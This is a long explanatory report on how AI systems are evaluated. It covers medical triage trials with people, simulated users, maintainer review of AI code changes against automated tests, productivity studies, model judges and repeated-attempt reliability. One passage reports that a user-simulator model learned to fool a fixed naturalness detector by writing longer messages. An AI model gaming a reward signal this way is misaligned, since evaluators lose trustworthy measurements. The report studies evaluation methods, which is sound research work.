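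| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People with a model were no better than the control group at choosing a service and significantly worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it named one a little under half the time. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

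Bean and colleagues conclude in their summary of the study that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. The results support this for naming conditions, but they found no significant difference for choosing a service, which probably matters more to a patient.

The fall from 94.9% to below 34.5% probably overstates how much was lost when people used the models. An answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, while a model working alone could list many more. About a third of the conditions that the models mentioned in conversation were relevant. If each suggestion had an independent one-in-three chance of being relevant, a list of seven would include at least one relevant condition 94% of the time. The choice of service is a fairer comparison because people and models each picked one option,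 and the gap was at least 12 percentage points on average.

### Where the right answers went missing

GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. All three rates were well below what the models achieved when given the full case.

Others came up, but the participant did not use them. Let m be the share of conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition, and r the share of final answers that included one. Among people whose model mentioned a relevant condition, the share who then named one is at most

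r / m

For GPT-4o this is at most 34.5/65.7, or 53%, and for Command R+ at most 47%. So at least about half of these people left every relevant condition out of their answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants named in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking at random from the model's suggestions.

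Bean and colleagues also read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One person with the gallstones case did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The models made mistakes too. In two conversations, they gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. In two others, they focused on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. One model recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

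Two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the first said that the headache came on suddenly. Bean and colleagues treat the different advice as inconsistency in the model. But the second person also left out the sudden start, an important warning sign that a doctor would have asked about.

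Real users may also omit context unintentionally and get misleading replies as a result, according to *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), which analyses a large collection of real health conversations with chatbots.

### Why two cheaper tests failed to predict the result

Bean and colleagues checked whether a developer could have predicted these problems without recruiting anyone. They first tested the models on 236 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten cases. The models mostly reached the 60% pass mark. But a model's exam score on a condition was largely unrelated to how well people using that model did on the matching case. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

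The second test replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o, which was told to use everyday language, invent no symptoms and behave as if it had no medical knowledge. It talked to each of the three models ten times about each case, then answered the same two questions as the human participants.

The simulated patients did much better than people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right service 57.3% of the time. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did. Where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choosing a service, human participants scored only 2 to 3 points higher. On naming conditions, the simulated patients' scores had no relationship to the human participants' scores.

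Exam questions and simulated patients both skip steps where real conversations failed. An exam question supplies the facts and lists the right answer among the options. A simulated patient has the whole case in its prompt and can use GPT-4o's medical knowledge to judge the advice, regardless of its instructions.

The evidence that these tests overestimate the results is stronger than the evidence that they cannot predict them. Each comparison covered only ten cases per model, and only six of the exam questions were about tinnitus, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship.

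### Newer models

The models in this study date from 2024, and it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed since. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a similar trial with 6,360 people, ran from April to July 2025, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, a site that lists medical trials. Participants read one of 48 short cases, answered without help, used either a DeepSeek model or a search engine, and then answered again. The researchers also tested several models and 33 doctors on the same cases. This design could separate what people know from what the tool adds, but the listing gives no results.

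Tests of newer models on their own have had mixed results. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested how well 22 models sorted 45 cases into emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that OpenAI's consumer health tool rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were.

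Measured failure rates in triage depend partly on the answer format. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six leading models on a widely reported triage benchmark, changing one part of the format at a time. On the four cases behind the headline result, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of answers with the original template, 50% when they could write freely about naturally worded cases, and 21% when they had to choose a letter for those same naturally worded cases. Every free-text answer counted as a failure advised getting medical care the same day. Most of these answers were conditional plans that depended on the patient's next message, so a test that ended after one reply could not show what the model would have advised next.

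A newer system has also worked with real patients. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), no conversation met the safety criteria for the supervising doctors to end it early, but the doctors amended up to six of them. The study is evidence that supervised use can go smoothly, but it took place at one hospital and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the patients were better off.

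### Asking before advising

Doctors don't expect patients to know which facts matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis.

To see if chatbots do this work, Hua and colleagues wrote four cases that open with a vague message and reveal the danger later. One begins "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". The patient turns out to have diabetes and has skipped an insulin dose, which can be life-threatening. In July 2026, the researchers gave the messages to one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with and without a short instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice.

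Without the instruction, 9 of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything; with it, none did. In the vomiting case, all three models suggested home care at first when they lacked the instruction, and none asked about long-term illness or regular medication. With the instruction, only one of the three asked about either, so it did not reliably lead the models to the most important fact.

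This is a small demonstration, with one run per case, model and condition. Advice in a first reply isn't always unsafe, and several replies also asked questions. But the test can detect a weakness that a complete written case would not reveal, because the writer of a complete case has already gathered the information a model would otherwise need to ask for.

### When a model helps the person using it

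The success rate of a person and a model working together (J) can be compared with the person's rate alone (P) or the model's rate alone (M). J − P is the benefit of having the model, and M − J is how much of the model's ability the person fails to get. In the Oxford study, M was well above J, and J was no higher than P. A model with a large M − J could still be well worth using if J is far above P.

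*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a much larger benefit in a randomised trial of 68 students. Those with a language model found the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI help and 65% without.

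Medical training may explain some of the contrast with the public, because a trained user knows which facts to pass on and can better judge the suggestions. But training doesn't guarantee a benefit. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* calls the evidence mixed and describes a trial of 50 clinicians in which GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning.

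Outside medicine, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned exam questions into conversations between people and models in ChatBench. Because the questions have answer keys, a program can grade the person's final answer after the conversation as easily as a model's own answer. However, exam questions are much tidier than most problems that people bring to a chatbot.

Another way to isolate cooperation is to leave out tasks that the model fails alone, as *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) does. If the model then fails a task with a teammate, a simple lack of ability is unlikely to be the reason. However, the test can't show whether a partnership could solve problems that the model could not solve alone.

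These designs answer different questions, even when they use the same medical case:

| Test | Who supplies the facts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exam question | The test writer | Does the model have the knowledge? |
| Full written case | The test writer | Can the model apply its knowledge when nothing is missing? |
| Vague opening, with the model's questions graded | A script or simulated user | Can the model find out what it needs to know? |
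| Whole conversation with a simulated user | A language model | Does the exchange work with a user who behaves like the simulator? |
| People with the model against people without it | The person | Does the model help these people? |

### How simulated users are built

The simplest way to build a simulated user is to give an ordinary chatbot a goal and tell it to act like a person. In τ-bench, for example, a language model plays an airline or shop customer to test whether a chatbot follows company rules. Testers can add a persona, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes.

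Another method is to train a model to write the user's side of a conversation, using messages that real people wrote to chatbots. ChatBench trained a simulator to write the first question and the follow-ups, and to decide when to stop and give an answer.

*Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots prompted to act as users convey the details they are given but don't write like people. Models trained on real messages sound more natural, but they often go off task or end the conversation before stating every requirement.

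The user simulator UserLM-2.0 is trained first on real messages, then with rewards for both staying on task and sounding natural. The reward for naturalness comes from a second model that tries to distinguish simulated conversations from real ones. When the researchers kept this detector fixed, the simulator learned within 75 training steps to fool it by writing longer messages in fewer turns, so they retrained the detector every 25 steps.

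Gul and colleagues counted a simulated conversation as valid if it avoided basic faults such as copying out the task, ended properly, conveyed at least 80% of the required details, and passed as human on at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 met this standard in 46.2% of conversations, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most natural of the prompted chatbots, passed the naturalness part in only 10.2% of conversations. More than half of UserLM-2.0's conversations failed the standard even though it is fairly lenient, requiring a pass on only one detector.

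### How they differ from people

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took about 1,000 real conversations on subjects from health to travel planning, summarised what each user wanted, and had seven simulators pursue the same goals. They then compared the simulated conversations with the real ones on eight features, including emotion, feedback and personal details. The table shows three of the simpler measurements for some of the simulators.

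| User | Messages per conversation | Words per conversation | Language error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 7.0 | 150 | 9.2 |
| UserLM, trained on real messages | 7.4 | 90 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, told to act as a human user | 7.0 | 418 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3, told to act as a human user | 4.3 | 309 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2, told to act as a human user | 5.0 | 659 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.2, with a detailed persona | 7.0 | 2,102 | 6.5 |

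GPT-5.2 with a detailed persona wrote 14 times as many words as the real users. Detailed personas also made the other two prompted models wordier, so adding detail to a character doesn't necessarily make it more realistic. UserLM was closer to the real users on these measures, but it had the advantage of being trained on data from one of the two collections that supplied the real conversations.

Simulated users also tended to reveal more about their lives and plans, express more joy, and give much more positive feedback. Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated users are easier to talk to than people and could make chatbots look better than they are. That fits the medical study, in which simulated patients did better than human participants.

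Some of the measured differences may come from the chatbots, because users react to the replies they get. All the simulators talked to GPT-4o-mini, while the real people had talked to a variety of chatbots. The researchers also chose only real conversations with at least four user messages, which leaves out people who gave up after one bad answer.

A simulated user can also lower a model's score. If the simulator leaves out a requirement, the model being tested may fail because it lacks that information. Prompted simulators are more likely to inflate scores by giving too much information, and trained ones are more likely to lower scores by leaving things out.

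### When a simulated user is good enough

The main argument for simulated users is that they cost less than real people. Bean and colleagues paid their participants £2.25 each, or about £1.20 per response. At that rate, the 200,000 conversations in the sharding experiment by Laban and colleagues would have cost about £240,000 in payments alone, and Handa and Azad's 1.5 million would have cost about £1.8 million. With simulated users, researchers can afford to try many models and conditions.

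Simulated users also give the experimenter more control. The same simulator can play the same patient, with the same facts to reveal, for every model, while two groups of people always differ somewhat. Nobody is harmed if the model gives dangerous advice, so developers can test a system before it is safe enough for the public.

How realistic a simulator has to be depends on what it is for. Liu and colleagues measured whether simulators behave like people. Bean and colleagues judged their simulated patients by whether tests that used them gave the same results as tests with people. Meeting one standard doesn't guarantee meeting the other. A simulator can make convincing spelling mistakes and still accept advice that a real patient would ignore, or it can match the average human score while succeeding and failing on different cases than people do.

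A simulator that inflates scores can still help a developer choose between two versions of a model if it inflates both versions' scores equally. But suppose one version is better at drawing facts out of people who say little. A simulated user who volunteers everything would hide that advantage, and the developer might choose the version that is worse for real users.

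## Automatic tests and expert judgement of the same work

Testers also use a program or a model instead of people to decide whether the work is good enough. Researchers can measure the effect by having an automatic grader and experts judge the same work.

### What each grader can see

The usual automatic grader for a code change runs tests that give the program chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. For the web server that crashes on empty input, a test could send an empty message and check that the server replies with error code 400 and keeps running. A two-line repair would pass, and so would a forty-line repair that copies code from elsewhere in the project or a repair that damages a feature no test covers.

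A maintainer cares about long-winded code because other people will have to work on it later. But reading takes time, and a maintainer can miss a fault that a test would catch in a second. Defective hidden tests can also reject correct fixes that a maintainer would accept.

### Would the maintainers merge it?

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a direct comparison in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the software-testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for tasks in the benchmark, and 47 of the original human-written changes, all of which the projects had merged.

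METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave the main reason. The review was close to their normal work, with two exceptions. The projects' usual automatic checks could not run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed a set of tests. It also told them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any, which made the review more lenient.

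The main comparison covers only the AI changes that passed the benchmark's hidden tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject the rest. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed changes from 27 tasks, and they found an acceptable repair in only one task. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a much higher share of tasks, 23%, but they used a broader standard, and METR's sample was small and not random.

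The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, although the projects had merged every one of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by the human rate:

adjusted rate = share of the model's changes that maintainers accept / 0.68

A model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The automatic scores need no adjustment, because all the human-written changes passed the tests.

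On average, the automatic score was 24 percentage points higher than the adjusted maintainer score and 35 points higher than the unadjusted one. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while maintainers would have merged about 23% before the adjustment and 33% after it.

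The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the study can't show whether pytest is a strict project or had a strict reviewer.

### Why they said no

Some rejections were for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others were for more serious faults. Although these changes had passed the tests, they broke other code or didn't solve the problem at all.

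Models failed for different reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't properly fix the problem. Maintainers accepted only a few more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's failures were only about code quality, which is progress that acceptances alone don't show. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

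METR also converted both kinds of verdict into a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a person needs to do it.

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
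| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The individual figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length and METR had to extrapolate. METR is confident only in the large overall difference between the columns.

There is only weak evidence that the gap between the automatic scores and the maintainers' scores is growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the automatic ones.

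METR does not present the result as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompting might also fix many of the quality problems. The study used one benchmark and one harness, and its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

### Could noisy reviewing explain the gap?

If maintainers reject a third of the changes that their own projects once merged, their verdicts may seem too unreliable to correct a benchmark. The adjustment deals with part of this problem. Suppose that a share s of a model's changes is good enough to merge, that maintainers accept a good change 68% of the time, and that they accept a bad one with probability b. Then

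raw rate = 0.68 × s + b × (1 − s)

METR's adjustment is exact when b is zero. If maintainers also accept one bad change in ten, a raw rate of 34% implies an s of about 41%, not 50%. Accepting bad changes makes the models look better, so it can't have created the gap.

The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes, and METR's error estimates don't account for this. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. Using those values in the adjustment gives a gap of roughly 16 to 29 points. The size of the gap is therefore less certain than METR's figures indicate, but there is little doubt that it exists.

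METR also asked how close each change was to something the maintainer would merge. The human-written changes averaged about 90% of the way there, which suggests that many of the rejections concerned small points on which reviewers differ. METR then counted any change more than 80% of the way there as a success. About 85% of the human-written changes met this easier standard. The models' adjusted scores were still roughly half their automatic scores, so disagreements over small points don't explain the gap.

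Other sources of error are harder to rule out. The maintainers may have recognised some of the old human-written changes, or guessed from the style of some code that a model had written it. They also reviewed several attempts at the same task, though METR found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient as they went.

### Larger changes and newer models

An earlier, smaller study by METR (2025) found a wider gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests. METR's researchers then read 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged as written.

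The tasks were much larger. The original human-written changes averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study, which leaves more room for mistakes. The reviewers were also stricter about tests. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, a fault that maintainers in the 2026 study were told to ignore. But each of the four also had at least two other faults, such as missing documentation or bad formatting, so they would have failed review even without that requirement.

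The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish the changes that had passed the automatic tests. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task, so a change that fails an all-or-nothing standard might still save someone most of the work. The estimates are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code, and they leave out the time a developer spends understanding the agent's work.

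Newer models may well do better with maintainers. *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, in The Decoder, reports the view of Joel Becker, a co-author of the 2026 study, that AI capabilities double every three to six months, which would quickly close even a tenfold gap. At that pace, a model's time horizon by maintainers' standards would rise from 8 minutes to 50 in about 8 to 16 months. The difference between the two kinds of grading could remain, however, because newer models would probably score higher on automatic tests too.

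Benchmark makers have also tried to make automatic grading reflect maintainers' judgement. FrontierCode 2.0, from the AI company Cognition, has 132 tasks in real open-source projects and is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge the agent's change. According to Artificial Analysis, the grading combines tests with a list of criteria that a language model checks, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero. The criteria cover some of the faults that tests miss, but how well the score predicts a merge depends on how closely the model's judgements match those of real maintainers.

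### Does the tool save time?

A maintainer judges one finished change. An employer or a developer may care more about whether people work faster with AI, after counting the time they spend checking and repairing its output.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal probability, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working time, including any revisions after review.

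The main result is the change in time,

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saved time. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, which can rise simply because people write longer code or split up their work. Becker and colleagues avoided this by fixing each task before the coin toss.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
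|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that took an hour without AI would have taken the developers about 71 minutes with it, but they would have believed it took 48. The confidence interval is wide, from 2% to 39% slower. The participants knew their code very well and worked on large projects with high standards, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings or later models.

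At the time, the best models could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. METR suggests that the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. The developers had to meet the standards of a strict project, and code that passes tests may still need more work to meet them.

### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In its February update, METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both are consistent with no effect.

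METR considers these estimates unreliable. Some developers would not take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One developer said working without AI was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some participants ran several agents at once, so they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

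The missing developers and tasks are probably the ones that gain most from AI, so the trial likely underestimates the time saved. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the trial, supports this. It estimates a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time. However, it can't include the tasks that developers never submitted.

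Surveys avoid the problem of withheld tasks, but respondents can again be wrong about how much AI helps them. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. By 2026, the evidence suggested that AI sped up many developers, but neither the second trial nor the survey gave a good estimate of by how much.

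### More code, fewer releases

Company records avoid both problems because they cover everyone's ordinary work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

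Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not have caused all of this increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with their coworkers in the same month, and estimated that AI use had raised output by about half. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests.

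Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, did not rise as a share of all pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but neither measure would detect code that works now and becomes hard to maintain. A revert also requires someone to notice the fault. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

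In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, to finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many projects keep their code, and compared each AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of all the AI tools they studied, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

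| What they counted | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Someone who measured commits would report a 180% increase, and someone who measured releases would report 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to later stages of the work, such as review, that still depend on people. In their model, each stage combines the output X of the previous stage with human effort H. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If both have equal weight, an assumption made here for illustration, the output of the stage is

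Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

When X and H are both 1, Y is 1. Doubling X raises Y to only 1.21, and even an unlimited supply of code can't raise it above 1.26 unless people put in more effort.

The company study and the GitHub study agree more than their headline results suggest. Both found that the number of pull requests at least doubled, but only Demirer and colleagues also measured releases; He and colleagues did not. The company had ideal conditions for AI, including no limits on how much developers could use it, so its gains are probably higher than average. The GitHub study leaves out most software that companies build for their own use. Neither study assigned the tools at random, so some of the gains may reflect which developers chose to use AI and when.

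Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data are consistent with both explanations.

### Experts and model judges on office work

Tests can grade software automatically, but an automatic grader for a legal memo or a sales presentation has to be another model. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, compares such a grader with experts. Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals compare unlabelled pieces of work on 220 tasks, and each comparison took over an hour. They also trained a version of GPT-5 to make the same choices.

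They gave each verdict a score of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between verdicts H and A is the average of

1 − |H − A|

Two experts agreed 71% of the time by this measure, and the automatic grader agreed with an expert 66% of the time. The difference is small, but two graders choosing at random would already agree 50% of the time, so the experts were 21 points above chance and the automatic grader was 16 points above it.

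Expert disagreement matters less for a model's average score than for a single verdict. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task for each model, so graders' individual preferences largely cancelled out, but grading more tasks does not remove a bias that graders share. They still recommend human experts over the automatic grader. It agreed less well with experts on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access.

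Experts can also judge how bad a failure is. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to re-examine work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. The experts most often rated it usable but weaker. About 29% of the time they rated it bad or worse, including roughly 3% for catastrophic failures, such as a wrong diagnosis. But in 23% of the ratings they preferred the model's work after all, which again shows how often experts disagree.

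Artificial Analysis uses the same tasks in its own benchmark, GDPval-AA, where models are the only judges. In June 2026 it replaced its single judge with three, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. For another of its benchmarks, the firm explains that a panel reduces bias towards work from a judge's own model family. But a panel can't remove a preference all the judges share, such as a taste for polished formatting over correct figures.

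The results are Elo ratings, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866 and Meta's Muse Wonder Full second at 1857. A 9-point lead means that the judges should prefer the leader's work about 51% of the time, and each rating has a margin of error of about 25 points, so the two are effectively tied. The June version of the scale set human experts at about 1000, but the current one uses a DeepSeek model, set at 1600, as its reference point. A rating of 1866 therefore reflects how model judges compare a model's work with that of other models, and it doesn't by itself show how often a professional would choose the model's work over a colleague's.

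### When the experts' standards change

Expert standards can also change. METR acknowledges that maintainers may change what they accept as agents write and review more code. Some of today's requirements exist because people have to read the code, and METR's 2025 study raises the possibility that these requirements will matter less if agents do most of the maintenance. Code that a maintainer rejected for poor style in 2026 might then be acceptable a few years later.

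Standards can also slip because reviewers have too much to read. In the company He and colleagues studied, most of the additional reviewing was approvals without comment. *On Autopilot* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without any explicit review. A merge under those conditions is weaker evidence of quality than an acceptance in METR's study, where maintainers had to read each change and give a verdict.

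Researchers who repeat the merge study could check for such a shift by giving reviewers some of the same human-written changes each time. If the acceptance rate for those changes rose from 68% to 85%, the reviewers would have become more lenient, and that would account for part of any improvement in the models' raw scores.

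## Attempts, budgets and working conditions

The agents in METR's merge study had one attempt at each task. Other tests allow several attempts, or require a system to succeed on every attempt. Tests also differ in the tools they provide, the amount of text a system may produce, and whether anyone helps when it gets stuck. These conditions affect whether a score reflects a system's best, average or most dependable performance.

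### One success or success every time

Suppose a system solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. With k attempts, its chances are

pass@k (at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k (success every time) = p^k

If a system has an 80% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts but only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times. A developer could truthfully report 99.97%, 80% or 33% for the same system on the same task.

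Which figure is useful depends partly on how easily someone can recognise a success. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can let a model try a hundred times and keep the one proof that passes. Someone with five drafts of a contract and no way to tell which is sound gains much less from the extra attempts. A customer service agent that issues refunds has to handle every customer correctly.

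The formulas work on one task at a time, so a benchmark's average score isn't enough to apply them. For example, two models could both score 80% on a single attempt if Model A had an 80% chance of solving each task, while Model B always solved 80% of the tasks and never solved the rest.

| | One attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
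| Model B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Real models fall in between. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 17 programming tasks, with five trials per task. Using the SimpleAgent harness, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 77.1% chance of succeeding in all three. If its chance of success were the same on every task, the 96.5% would imply about a 67% chance per attempt and only a 30% chance of three successes in a row. So it must solve most tasks almost every time and be inconsistent on a few.

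Five trials are enough to estimate success rates over three attempts. If four of the five trials succeed, 4 of the 10 possible sets of three trials contain only successes, so the estimated chance of succeeding on all three attempts is 40%. All 10 sets contain at least one success, so the estimated chance of succeeding at least once is 100%.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Most benchmarks for leading models use hard questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 544 easy prompts to test whether models get them right every time. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

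Kelly and colleagues at Google collected social media posts about elementary mistakes by leading models. They used these to draw up a list of skills, then wrote new questions for each skill. A question had to be simple to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a wrong answer had to look absurd coming from a leading model. At least one of five models also had to get the question wrong at least once in four tries.

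Each question in the final version of Humanity's First Exam belongs to a family of four, the original and three variations. A model answers each question four times and gets credit for the family only if all 16 answers are correct (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The models could not search the web or run code.

The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on one try, and all five scored 100% when they needed only one success in four tries. Under the strict rule, these five averaged 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%, although even the weakest could solve nearly every family with repeated tries.

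Faisal reports a single-try score of 97.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If its mistakes were random, it would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time. It did so for 92.4% of the families, so its mistakes are concentrated in a few of them. This is better for users than random mistakes, because they can learn which kinds of question to check.

An image appeared in 58% of the prompts, and errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), misjudging a position, direction or path in an image accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. Kelly and colleagues also found that letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text.

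The exam is a poor guide to how often models fail on easy questions, because its makers chose questions that a model had already answered incorrectly. This screening may also have affected the ranking. Of the five models used, two were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so if new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, the exam is slightly harder for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's.

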